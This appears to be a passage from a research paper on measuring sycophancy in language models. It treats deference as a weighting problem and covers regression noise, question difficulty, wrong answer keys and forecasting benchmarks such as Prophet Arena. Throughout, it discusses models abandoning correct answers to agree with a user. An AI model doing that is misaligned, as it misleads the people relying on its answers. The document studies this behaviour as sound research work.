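With a lot of noise, this slope approaches 1, whatever the weights. In the footbridge example, *h* is 0.25. A model with exactly that weight should have a slope of zero, but if its answers vary with a standard deviation of just 5 metres, the slope is 25/50 = 0.5. Without noise, a slope of 0.5 would mean the model gives its own view twice the efficient weight. The same noise moves the slope of an over-deferring model with *k* = 0.10 from −1.5 to +0.66, so the test gets the direction of its mistake wrong. The positive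 slope reveals a real inefficiency, since anyone could improve these forecasts by moving them towards the user's opinion. But the cause is inconsistency, and the model would not do better by trusting users more.

In the regressions on *u* − *m*, only noise in *m* causes bias. Let λ be the share of the variance of the measured *u* − *m* that is real:

λ = *V*<sub>d</sub> / (*V*<sub>d</sub> + *N*<sub>m</sub>).

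If *f* comes from a separate conversation, the noise in *m* has no effect on it, and the three slopes become

- movement: 1 − λ*k*,
- outcome: 1 − λ*h*, and
- error: λ(*k* − *h*).

Noise in the measured *m* makes the movement regression exaggerate the weight on the opinion. When the measured *m* is too low, both *f* − *m* and *u* − *m* are too high, so the model seems to have moved towards the user. The outcome regression exaggerates the weight that the opinion deserves for the same reason. These biases mostly cancel in the error regression, where noise only shrinks the slope towards zero, so it can hide misweighting but can't create it or reverse its direction.

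This is no longer true if the model sees its first answer and uses it as its own forecast. The noise in *m* then carries over into *f*, and the error slope becomes *k* − λ*h*, which is biased towards under-deference. Here are the slopes for the footbridge example with noise in *m* that has a standard deviation of 10 metres, so that λ is 0.8:

| *k* | True movement slope | Measured, separate conversations | True error slope | Measured, separate conversations | Measured, first answer visible |
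|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.30 |

### Using repeated samples to remove the bias

The simplest remedy is to ask for *m* several times and average the answers. With ten answers per question, the noise variance in the table falls from 100 to 10, and the first model's measured error slope is −0.146, close to the true −0.15.

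Two answers are enough if the researcher uses one as an instrument for the other. An instrument is a second measurement that contains the same signal but not the same noise. Call the two answers *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>. The corrected error slope is

Cov(*z* − *f*, *u* − *m*<sub>2</sub>) / Cov(*u* − *m*<sub>1</sub>, *u* − *m*<sub>2</sub>).

An ordinary regression divides by the variance of *u* − *m*<sub>1</sub>, which is 500 in the example because it includes the noise. This formula divides by a covariance instead, which is 400 because the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other. For the first model, the slope changes from −60/500 = −0.12 to −60/400 = −0.15. The same formula corrects the movement and outcome slopes if *f* − *m*<sub>1</sub> or *z* − *m*<sub>1</sub> replaces *z* − *f*. A researcher who has no measure of *m* can also use it to correct Chen and Jiang's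 regression, by collecting a second final forecast, *f*<sub>2</sub>, and using *f*<sub>2</sub> − *u* as an instrument for *f*<sub>1</sub> − *u*. The corrected slopes are less precise than ordinary ones, so averaging is better when extra answers are easy to collect. Averaging is also simpler for the logistic regression on yes/no questions, where this formula doesn't hold exactly.

Both remedies require noise that differs between the two answers. If the researcher sets the model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to zero, asking again will usually produce the same answer, and the second measurement adds nothing. The answer may still depend on incidental details of the wording, so it is better to word the question differently each time. The two answers must still measure the same thing, however. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the numbers and verbal labels had a correlation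 of only 0.13, which is far too low for one to serve as an instrument for the other.

### When to recalibrate first

Recalibration is essential when *m* goes into Bayes' rule, as it does whenever the benchmark is a stated reliability. If a model says it is 95% confident but is right 75% of the time, it should switch its answer when an adviser with 80% accuracy disagrees, but using the raw 95% in the calculation would wrongly favor keeping it. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this mistake by estimating their correction on 40,000 separate questions and applying it to both the first and the final confidence.

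Applying a correction to *m* alone creates movement that never happened. Suppose a model says 90% before and after hearing an opinion, and the correction lowers 90% to 75%. If the researcher corrects only *m*, the model appears to have moved from 75% to 90%. Atwell and colleagues ran into a version of this problem, because they had correct answers only for the questions without evidence. Recalibrating just those probabilities increased the Bayesian error. They then shifted the later probabilities by the same amount in log-odds,

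L(new *f*) = L(*f*) + L(new *m*) − L(*m*),

and the error fell below its original level. The shift keeps the size of each movement in log-odds unchanged, which is a drawback if the model exaggerates its movements as much as its confidence.

The log-odds regressions mostly don't need recalibration. A common correction, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. Applying it to *m* changes the weight on *m* by the same factor in both regressions, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. The final forecast should normally stay as the model gave it, because the test is meant to measure its errors.

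A correction can also take the user into account. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, propose a method called SyRoUP, which extends Platt scaling with terms for what the user did. If *Z* is the model's raw confidence score, the log-odds that its answer is correct are

*αZ* + *β* + *γ*<sub>j</sub> + *δ*<sub>j</sub>*Z*,

where *j* is one of four cases: the user suggested no answer, suggested one without saying how sure they were, said they were about 20% sure, or said they were about 80% sure. The same raw confidence can therefore mean different things depending on the user.

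Sicilia and colleagues compared how much of the variation in correctness SyRoUP and ordinary Platt scaling each explained. In one test, they used token probabilities to predict whether models were right about how conversations would end. SyRoUP explained 5.0% of the variation and Platt scaling explained none when users who said they were 80% sure were right 80% of the time and those who said they were 20% sure were right 20% of the time. There was no clear improvement when users were right half the time regardless of their stated confidence. On factual questions, the gain was largest when every suggestion was correct, with SyRoUP explaining 13.1% and Platt scaling 2.0%. Much of that gain probably comes from SyRoUP learning that models do better when they are given the correct answer.

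Correcting *f* with SyRoUP before an efficiency test would be a mistake, because it could remove some of the error that the test is meant to detect. But SyRoUP's extra terms can themselves be used as a test. If a model's final confidence were calibrated and efficient, nothing about the user would improve predictions of whether its answer was correct, and every *γ* and *δ* would be zero. SyRoUP has no term for whether the model's answer matches the user's suggestion, so a researcher would need to add one. A negative coefficient on that term would mean that the model is too confident when it agrees with the user, which is over-deference.

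## Separating deference from question difficulty

Models change their answers more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Some of this is sensible, because a model that is likely to be wrong has more to gain from another opinion. A flip rate therefore depends on both how much the model knows and how it weighs opinions. A weak model that uses opinions perfectly can have the same flip rate as a strong model that gives in too easily.

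### Why distance can't measure deference

Economists ran into this problem when they measured herding by how close analysts' forecasts were to the consensus. In the model of Chen and Jiang, the average squared distance between the final forecast and the consensus is

E[(*f* − *u*)²] = (*h* / *p*<sub>u</sub>) × (*k*/*h*)²,

where *p*<sub>u</sub> is the precision of the consensus. The distance depends on the analyst's weighting, through *k*/*h*, but also on the quality of their information, through *h*. If *p*<sub>u</sub> is 1, the formula simplifies to *k*²/*h*. Here are two forecasters with the same distance:

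| | *h* | *k* | Squared distance from the consensus | Squared distance from own forecast | Slope, 1 − *h*/*k* | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Poorly informed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Only the well-informed forecaster defers too much, giving their own information half the weight it deserves. The other forecaster has little information and is right to stay close to the consensus.

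The distance from the forecaster's own forecast, (1 − *k*)²/*h*, is the nearest equivalent of a flip rate. It is even more misleading, because the efficient forecaster moves much further than the one who over-defers. Accuracy isn't a reliable sign of over-deference either, since the over-deferring forecaster has half the error of the efficient one.

This also happens with real analysts. Chen and Jiang found that more skilled analysts strayed further from the consensus, even though they overweighted their own information less. Anyone who judged the analysts by their distance from the consensus would have wrongly concluded that the more skilled ones overweighted their information most.

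### An example with 2,000 questions

Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 easy yes/no questions right and 60% of 1,000 hard ones. A user is right 75% of the time on both kinds, and the user's mistakes are independent of the model's.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 675 | 450 | 1,125 |
| Model right, user wrong | 225 | 150 | 375 |
| Model wrong, user right | 75 | 300 | 375 |
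| Both wrong | 25 | 100 | 125 |

The model is right in 75% of the 300 easy disagreements, and the user is right in 67% of the 450 hard ones. An efficient model therefore keeps its answer on easy questions and adopts the user's on hard ones. It changes its answer in 450 of 750 disagreements, or 60%, and gives 1,125 + 225 + 300 = 1,650 correct answers.

| Policy | Flip rate | Accuracy | Flip rate when the model was right and the user wrong |
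|---|---|---|---|
| Yield on hard questions only | 60% | 82.5% | 40% |
| Yield at random in 60% of disagreements | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Never yield | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Always yield | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The efficient model and the random one have the same flip rate, but the efficient model is 7.5 percentage points more accurate. On a benchmark that counts only cases where the model starts out right and the user is wrong, the efficient model would have a 40% sycophancy rate, and the model that never yields would get a perfect score. Training the efficient model to get that perfect score would save 150 correct answers and lose 300.

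The efficient policy only works if the model can tell easy questions from hard ones. If it can't, it has no basis for favoring either answer in a disagreement, because the model and the user are each right in 375 of the 750. Its expected accuracy is then the same whether it yields always, never or at random. If it can give a probability instead of an answer, it should give 50%. A researcher who sorted the answers of a randomly yielding model by difficulty would find that it yields too often on easy questions and too rarely on hard ones. This happens because the model can't tell when it is likely to be wrong, not because it misuses the information it has.

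The example also helps decide whether to judge a change of answer before or after the truth is known. The efficient model flips 450 times, and 150 of those flips replace a right answer with a wrong one. Shapira and colleagues judge a change by the support available at the time, and by that standard all 450 flips were correct decisions.

But applying that standard still requires outcomes. We know that the user is right in two thirds of the hard disagreements only because we counted how often the user was right. A single outcome is little evidence of whether the model should have yielded on that question, so we have to judge its decisions from the outcomes of many similar questions. The efficient weight is a standard of this kind, because it describes the best decision before the truth is known but researchers estimate it from outcomes.

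### Does yielding when certain prove sycophancy?

Guo and colleagues tried to separate sycophancy from uncertainty by measuring the uncertainty first. Their method, MUSE, asks a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times and calculates the entropy of its answers,

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>a</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>a</sub>,

where *p*<sub>a</sub> is the share of samples that chose option *a*. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. The model then answers a shortened version of the question, with the correct option and three random wrong ones. Finally, it sees a new option, which is also wrong, and has to choose between that and its first answer.

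They tested six open-weight models and GPT-5.4 on four sets of ten-option questions. (GPT-5.4 answered fewer questions, 50 times each.) The table shows how often the models switched, in percent, at zero entropy and at positive entropy:

| Model | Medical diagnosis | Medical treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 37.1 → 50.5 | 32.2 → 43.1 | 13.5 → 40.9 | 22.8 → 33.6 |
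| Gemma 3 27B | 39.9 → 53.2 | 26.2 → 32.0 | 11.8 → 29.1 | 14.1 → 17.4 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 25.2 → 25.4 | 23.2 → 32.5 | 7.4 → 21.4 | 7.4 → 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 48.9 → 67.2 | 45.0 → 56.4 | 20.0 → 60.6 | 40.4 → 61.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.4 → 14.8 | 10.9 → 11.0 | 5.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 → 48.2 | 24.3 → 54.5 | 7.0 → 77.2 | 10.0 → 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6 → 18.1 | 9.8 → 16.3 | 5.5 → 21.9 | 13.9 → 29.9 |
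| Average | 29.0 → 39.6 | 24.5 → 35.1 | 10.1 → 37.6 | 16.2 → 29.9 |

The rate was higher at positive entropy in 27 of 28 comparisons, which is good evidence that models yield more when they are unsure. Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and conclude that the usual measures, which pool all questions, overestimate sycophancy. Even by their definition, the overestimate is small, since the average pooled rates are only 2 to 3 points above the rates at zero entropy.

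The definition is doubtful, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The data came from a graduate course, and nobody logged the exact model versions. But when Ding repeated the test on 48 questions with a known version, GPT-4.1 was just as consistent, and its most common answer was right 48% of the time.

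Newer and larger models have the same problem, though they make fewer mistakes overall. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of 1,037 law school admission questions, and that they typically repeated their wrong answers all five times. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while consistent errors did not. Reasoning can also make errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. On MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that supplied MUSE's economics and business questions, reasoning raised this probability from 0.60 to 0.75 for the smaller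 model and from 0.59 to 0.77 for the larger one.

A model may have good reason to switch even when its answers never vary. For example, suppose a model's consistent answers to four-option questions are right 52% of the time, as GPT-4.1's roughly were, and a user is right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and evenly spread, the user is right in 63% of disagreements and the model in 23%. The model should switch whenever they disagree, yet MUSE would classify every switch as pure sycophancy. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the models' zero-entropy answers were right, so we can't calculate how often they should have switched.

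Another problem is that the new option was always wrong. If the models are judged by outcomes, every switch was over-deference, whatever the entropy. Given only what the models could know, the right amount of switching rises gradually with uncertainty and depends on how often such suggestions are correct. Zero entropy isn't a natural dividing line by either standard, so some of the switching at positive entropy, including part of Llama's 77%, may also be sycophantic.

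In the main experiment, the prompt asked the model to consider the new option without claiming it was correct, so "sycophancy" is a strange name for the result. When Guo and colleagues attributed the option to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists, some models switched more often even at zero entropy. An efficient model would also yield more to a physician than to a bare suggestion, though Guo and colleagues interpret the increase as a vulnerability to authority.

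The two steps may also use different sets of options. Guo and colleagues describe the entropy as covering all ten options, but the first answer came from a list of four. If a model always picks the same wrong option out of ten, that option has only a one-in-three chance of being on the shorter list. If it isn't on that list, the answer the model abandons is not the one it was certain of.

### Starting from correct answers

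Many benchmarks keep only the questions that the model first answered correctly, and then have the user argue for a wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues' main experiments work this way. Every switch to the user's answer is then harmful, which makes the results easy to interpret. But the efficient weight on the model's own answer is 1 by construction, so these benchmarks can't detect under-deference. An efficient model that didn't know how the questions were selected would still sometimes adopt the user's answer and appear sycophantic.

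If we select the questions a model first answered correctly, we include some lucky guesses. Suppose the model in the 2,000-question example answers partly at random, with a 60% chance of being right each time it sees a hard question and a 90% chance each time it sees an easy one. If we ask it everything twice without any user's opinion, it will change 90 of its 900 correct answers on easy questions and 240 of its 600 on hard ones, which is a flip rate of 22%.

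In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) have a good way to separate deference from question difficulty. They put each logic puzzle to a model in 13 conversations, which began with the same question and then applied different kinds of pressure. To classify the puzzle for one conversation, they used the model's first answers in the other 12, so the answer under test played no part in choosing the question. They counted the puzzle as solvable if at least 80% of those 12 answers were right, and as unsolvable if at most 20% were.

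On the harder puzzles, eight models run without reasoning adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. The models yielded mostly because they didn't know the answer. Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with maximum reasoning. These two solved nearly all of the puzzles and never adopted the user's answer.

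Yang and colleagues also varied the difficulty while keeping the puzzle the same. They wrote pairs of questions about one set of clues and used a solver to find the fewest clues needed to refute the user's claim. Models adopted the claim 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough and 48.0% of the time when it took 12 or 16. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated easy and hard questions, because the text the model reads is almost identical.

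It is unclear whether 35.5% is too high. The user was always wrong, but the models weren't told that. A model that solves a puzzle at most 20% of the time should nearly always adopt the answer of a user who solves half of such puzzles, so 35.5% could be too low.

Keeping questions that the model first answered incorrectly doesn't fix the problem if the user is still always wrong. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six older models with suggestions that matched neither the model's answer nor the correct one. Without reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the user's suggestion 8% of the time when its original answer was right and 25% when it was wrong. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 32% and 61%. The rate was higher when the original answer was wrong in 23 of 24 comparisons across models, prompts and sources. A rate that combines both groups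 therefore counts many switches from one wrong answer to another as failures, even though they don't reduce accuracy.

Selection also makes it harder to compare models, because each one gets its own set of questions. A stronger model's set includes harder questions, on which it may be less confident. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, moving the formatting instruction raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B yielded by 14.3 points on the 42 questions it had answered correctly, but by 19.0 points on the 36 that Qwen3-4B had also answered correctly. Using only shared questions makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the questions that only the stronger model can answer.

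### Ways to control for difficulty

The log-odds regressions already control for difficulty if the model's confidence reflects it. In the 2,000-question example, a calibrated model has log-odds of 2.20 on easy questions and 0.41 on hard ones, while the user's are 1.10 on both. A model that adds the two will keep its answer on easy questions and yield on hard ones. The efficient regression weights are 1 for the model and 1 for the user on both kinds of question, even though the efficient decision differs.

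The regressions for numerical questions need more care, because they estimate a single weight for all questions. Suppose the user's errors have a variance of 100 throughout, while the model's have a variance of 25 on easy questions and 300 on an equal number of hard ones. A model that gives its own forecast a weight of 0.38 everywhere will have an error slope of zero overall, but not on either kind of question:

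| Questions | *h* | *k* | Error slope, *k* − *h* | Squared error if it ignored the user | Actual squared error | Efficient squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.38 | −0.42 | 25 | 42 | 20 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.38 | +0.13 | 300 | 82 | 75 |

This model passes the pooled test although it would do better to ignore the user on every easy question.

Sorting the questions into bins by the model's own confidence and running the regressions in each bin would expose the mistake. Confidence bins also fit the definition of efficiency best, because they use only information the model had. The researcher should sort by one measurement of confidence and use another in the regression, or lucky guesses will end up in the high-confidence bins. However, the measurement may miss some of the model's doubts. The bins will then mix easy and hard questions, and a model that reacts sensibly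 to its doubts will seem to yield at random.

Another option is to give each question its own intercept, as Botas and colleagues do for each proposition, so that the intercept absorbs the difficulty. This works well for measuring movement but would be a serious mistake in the error regression. There, the outcome and the model's own forecast don't vary within a question, so every user looks uninformative and the error slope becomes −(1 − *k*). Any model that responds to opinions at all would appear to over-defer.

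Presenting a right and a wrong opinion on every question, in separate conversations, removes question difficulty as a confound because both opinions are tested on the same questions. In SycEval, correct suggestions followed only wrong first answers, so a model might have accepted them because they were correct or because the questions were hard. *Check My Work?* (2025) compared simulated students who mentioned the correct answer with students who mentioned an incorrect one, and found that five models were more likely to give the correct answer to the first group. If the prompt doesn't indicate the user's reliability, the researcher can use one set of responses to study users with different accuracy rates. To represent a user who is right 75% of the time, the regressions should weight rows with right opinions by 0.75 and rows with wrong ones by 0.25.

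Researchers can also estimate a question's difficulty from other models' answers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, with language models as the test-takers. In its simplest form, the log-odds that a model answers a question correctly equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and researchers estimate both from a large table of right and wrong answers. The difficulty estimate doesn't depend on the tested model's confidence or luck.

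However, many models may not provide much more information than a few. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often choose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often. In one dataset, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Tan and colleagues found less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Their questions had no answer options, which makes identical mistakes less likely, and the Llama model was much larger than the Qwen model.

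The tested model also may not know how difficult a question is for other models. If its error slope varies with this difficulty but is close to zero in every confidence bin, the model is probably weighing opinions well but judging its own ability badly. Difficulty for other models is therefore useful for diagnosing poor self-assessment, but the test for over-deference should use confidence bins.

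Questions about future events avoid some of these problems. Nobody knows the answers when the model makes its forecasts, so researchers can't select questions it got right or arrange for the user always to be wrong. But some events are easier to predict than others. In *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026), ten models forecast the outcomes of 150 prediction markets without seeing the prices. When Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed with the market by more than 20 points, it beat the market in 81% of cases where the price was between 40% and 60%, but in only 20% of cases where the price was below 10% or above 90%. A single weight for all of these questions would be wrong for most of them.

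For most tests, the best combination is probably a right and a wrong opinion on every question, with separate results for each confidence bin.

### Wrong answer keys

Questions with wrong answer keys look like very hard questions. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has wrong labels on about 6.7% of its questions, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes wrong keys, ambiguous questions and grading problems in nine popular benchmarks.

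Even a low error rate in the answer key matters a lot when a researcher tests only questions where the model's first answer was marked wrong. Suppose 6.7% of the keys for 1,000 four-option questions are wrong, and a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, regardless of whether the key is right. About 158 of its answers will be marked wrong, but 60 of those will be correct. If the user then "corrects" the model with the key's answer, the correction will be mistaken in 38% of cases, and a model that sensibly rejected it would seem to under-defer. The share rises to 69% for a model that is right 97% of the time, so the test becomes less reliable as models improve.

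Wrong answer keys affect the outcome and error regressions but not the movement regression. They can be found by looking for questions on which several good models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *From Small to Large* (2026) identified 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. One referred to a missing figure, and another had a corrupted answer option. The study describes these questions only as needing review. That is the right approach, because deleting them all automatically would also remove questions on which the models share a real misconception, where a well-informed user is most valuable.

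### When users find the same questions hard

The user in the 2,000-question example was equally reliable on easy and hard questions. Real users usually aren't, and this can change what the model should do. All three users below are right 75% of the time overall:

| User's accuracy on easy and hard questions | Best policy | Accuracy with the best policy | Accuracy if the model yields only on hard questions |
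|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | Yield on hard questions | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 85% and 65% | Yield on hard questions | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 95% and 55% | Yield on easy questions | 77.5% | 72.5% |

With the last user, the model should do the opposite of what it did before. Yielding when unsure would make it less accurate than never yielding.

The overlap between the questions that people find hard and those that models find hard varies a lot. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles that three people had also judged. Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles that all three people got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed, so it had nothing to learn from their answers there. In *TimeSeek*, the size of a model's errors correlated with the size of the market's at between 0.19 and 0.41.

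A model may also be able to estimate its own uncertainty without being able to estimate how likely its user is to be wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested how well models predict the difficulty of exam questions for students. Predicted and actual difficulty had a correlation of only 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for GPT-4.1, and the models' predictions agreed more with each other than with the students' results.

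With simulated users, the researcher can avoid this problem by making the stated reliability true at every level of difficulty. With real users, the researcher needs to estimate the efficient weight separately for each level. If the model then defers too much on hard questions, the researcher can usefully follow up by telling it how reliable its users are on questions of that kind. If the model stops over-deferring, it didn't know how reliable its users were; otherwise, it is giving their opinions too much weight.

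## Tests with crowd forecasts and market prices

Questions about the future suit an efficiency test because nobody knows the answers when the model gives its forecasts, so the answers can't be in its training data. The stated opinion can be a consensus, such as the median forecast on Metaculus or the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 80 cents implies a probability of roughly 80%. A consensus has a public record on many past questions, so researchers can measure its reliability, which a model may also have learned.

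The main drawback is the wait for outcomes. Researchers often avoid this by asking about past events and hiding later news from the model, but the news tends to leak. Alur and colleagues, who built the AIA Forecaster forecasting system, asked a search service for information about a company's shares as of July 2024, and it returned the share price from July 2025. They estimate that such leaks affected only 1.65% of search results and barely changed their system's scores. But when they tried the open-weight model OSS-120b, leaks affected 57% of the questions, and the model appeared to beat the market. Leaks make the model's own forecast look more accurate than it would be in real use. This raises the estimate of *h*, so a model that sensibly follows the market could appear to over-defer.

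Another shortcut is to score forecasts before the outcome is known. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a forecasting benchmark, scores open market questions by how far a forecast is from the previous day's crowd forecast. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, since crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the event gets closer. It would be a mistake in an efficiency test, because a model that copied the crowd would look almost perfect until the crowd forecast changed.

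### Inferring weights from average scores

Most published studies report average Brier scores instead of the slopes an efficiency test needs, but the scores still contain some information about the weights. Let *B*<sub>m</sub> be the average score of the model's own forecasts, *B*<sub>u</sub> the average score of the consensus, and *D* the average squared difference between the two forecasts. If the model gives its own forecast a weight of *k*, its final forecasts have an average score of

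*kB*<sub>m</sub> + (1 − *k*)*B*<sub>u</sub> − *k*(1 − *k*)*D*.

The last term is the benefit of combining, which grows with the amount of disagreement. The score is lowest, and therefore best, at

*h* = ½ − (*B*<sub>m</sub> − *B*<sub>u</sub>) / (2*D*),

and any other weight adds the usual penalty for misweighting, (*k* − *h*)²*D*. The penalty is the same on both sides of *h*, which allows some conclusions about *k* when *h* is between 0 and 1:

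- If the final forecasts score worse than the consensus alone, *k* is more than twice *h*, so the model under-defers.
- If they score worse than the model's own forecasts, 1 − *k* is more than twice 1 − *h*, so the model over-defers.
- If they score worse than a plain average of the two, *k* is further from *h* than 0.5 is, but it could be on either side.

These rules assume that the model uses the same weight on every question and that its final forecasts contain no random variation, which would add error.

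### GPT-4 and Claude 2 with a crowd median

In an early experiment of this kind, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2, then frontier models, 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament, three times each. After each forecast, they told the model the median forecast of the tournament's human participants and invited it to adjust its own. GPT-4's average Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15, which they report as improvements of 17% and 28%. But both models' final forecasts were significantly less accurate than a simple average of the model's first forecast and the human median.

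The median clearly helped, but the models didn't use it efficiently, since simple arithmetic did better. It is harder to say whether they moved too little or too far. The size of a model's adjustment correlated with its initial distance from the crowd at 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. The models therefore moved further when they disagreed more, but the correlation doesn't show what share of the distance they moved, because even a model that always moved a tenth of the way would have a correlation of 1.

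Knowing the crowd's score would help to settle this. The paper reports a score of 0.12, but it is unclear whether this belongs to the human median or the plain average. If it is the human median's score, both models would have done better by copying the crowd, so they gave their own forecasts more than twice the efficient weight. If it is the average's score, the models could have given their own forecasts either too much weight or too little. For example, if the crowd scored 0.15, the efficient weight on GPT-4's own forecast was about 0.44, and a weight of either 0.80 or 0.08 could have produced its final score of 0.14. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could run the movement and error regressions, although 31 questions are too few for a precise answer.

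The design also makes the result hard to generalise. The models could see their first answers, which tends to make models stick to them. The prompt encouraged them to move towards the crowd median by citing research that single forecasters rarely beat crowds, although it also warned against relying on the crowd too much. No condition asked the models to reconsider without the median, so some of the improvement may have come from a second attempt.

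### The AIA Forecaster and market prices

Alur and colleagues ran the outcome half of the test on their system's forecasts and market prices, requiring the two weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Unlike the log-odds regression, this gives *h* directly. Their benchmarks were FB-Market, which contains market questions from ForecastBench, and MarketLiquid, a harder set of questions on politics, economics and technology.

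| | FB-Market | MarketLiquid |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 76 | 1,610 |
| Score of the AIA Forecaster | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Score of the market price | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Weight on the AIA Forecaster (95% interval) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Weight on the price (95% interval) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |
| Score of the combination | 0.079 | 0.106 |

On MarketLiquid, the system was less accurate than the market but still warranted about a third of the weight, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. These figures imply that *D* is about 0.045, so the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points. They also imply that a plain average would have scored about 0.107, so the exact weight hardly matters here. The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each at five dates, so the interval should be wider if the calculation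 treated the questions as independent.

This result is good evidence that combining the two forecasts is valuable, but not that a model can combine them well. The researchers combined them with a regression after the outcomes were known. If they had shown the system the price and asked for a final forecast, it might have ignored the price or copied it, and the regression would have given the same weights.

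On FB-Market, the price added nothing, since the combination scored slightly worse than the system alone. The system had probably already seen the price, so this result doesn't show that it knew everything the market knew on its own. In a separate experiment on these questions, it scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, and 0.075 is also its score in the regression. If it had seen the price, the regression tests the efficiency of its final forecasts, meaning whether they left some of the price's information unused. The estimated weight of 0.14 on the price suggests that they left little unused, but the interval extends to 0.58. The regression also couldn't have detected over-deference, because the weights couldn't be negative.

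### Models that would have done better to copy the price

*ForecastBench* has results for the same 76 questions. Karger and colleagues tested several models both with and without the crowd forecast in the prompt. The best of these entries overall was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the crowd forecast and instructions for reasoning step by step. The table compares it with the AIA Forecaster:

| Forecaster | Without the price | Price alone | With the price |
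|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.133 | 0.096 | 0.107 |
| AIA Forecaster's model, no search | 0.116 | 0.096 | 0.103 |
| AIA Forecaster, with search | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.075 |

Seeing the price improved all three. The first two still did worse than the price alone, so by the first rule above they gave their own forecasts more than twice the efficient weight. Random variation may explain part of this. When Alur and colleagues averaged ten runs of their system on a larger set of questions, its score improved from 0.118 to 0.114, which suggests how much inconsistency between runs can add to the error. But Claude's final forecasts were 0.011 worse than the price, a larger gap than that improvement of 0.004.

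The AIA Forecaster with search is the most encouraging case because its final forecasts beat both its earlier forecasts and the market price. That would be very unlikely if it had ignored the price or just copied it. All of these comparisons are imprecise because there were only 76 questions.

Two other entries in *ForecastBench*, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo without step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.096 and 0.095 when given the crowd forecast. These scores look better than Claude's, but the models could have got them by copying that forecast. Under the formula, a model with *k* = 2*h* gets exactly the same score as one that copies, so only the individual forecasts can show which happened.

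### Prophet Arena

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, ran a much larger comparison on a benchmark called Prophet Arena. They gave 23 models identical summaries of the news together with the latest prices from the prediction market Kalshi. The results cover 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports. Here are the scores of five models and of the price itself, with 95% margins of error between 0.005 and 0.008:

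| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 |
| Market price | 0.187 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 |

Only GPT-5's forecasts were more accurate than the market price in its prompt, and the difference was within the margin of error. Llama 4 Scout would clearly have done better by copying the price, so it must have given the price too little weight, been inconsistent, or both.

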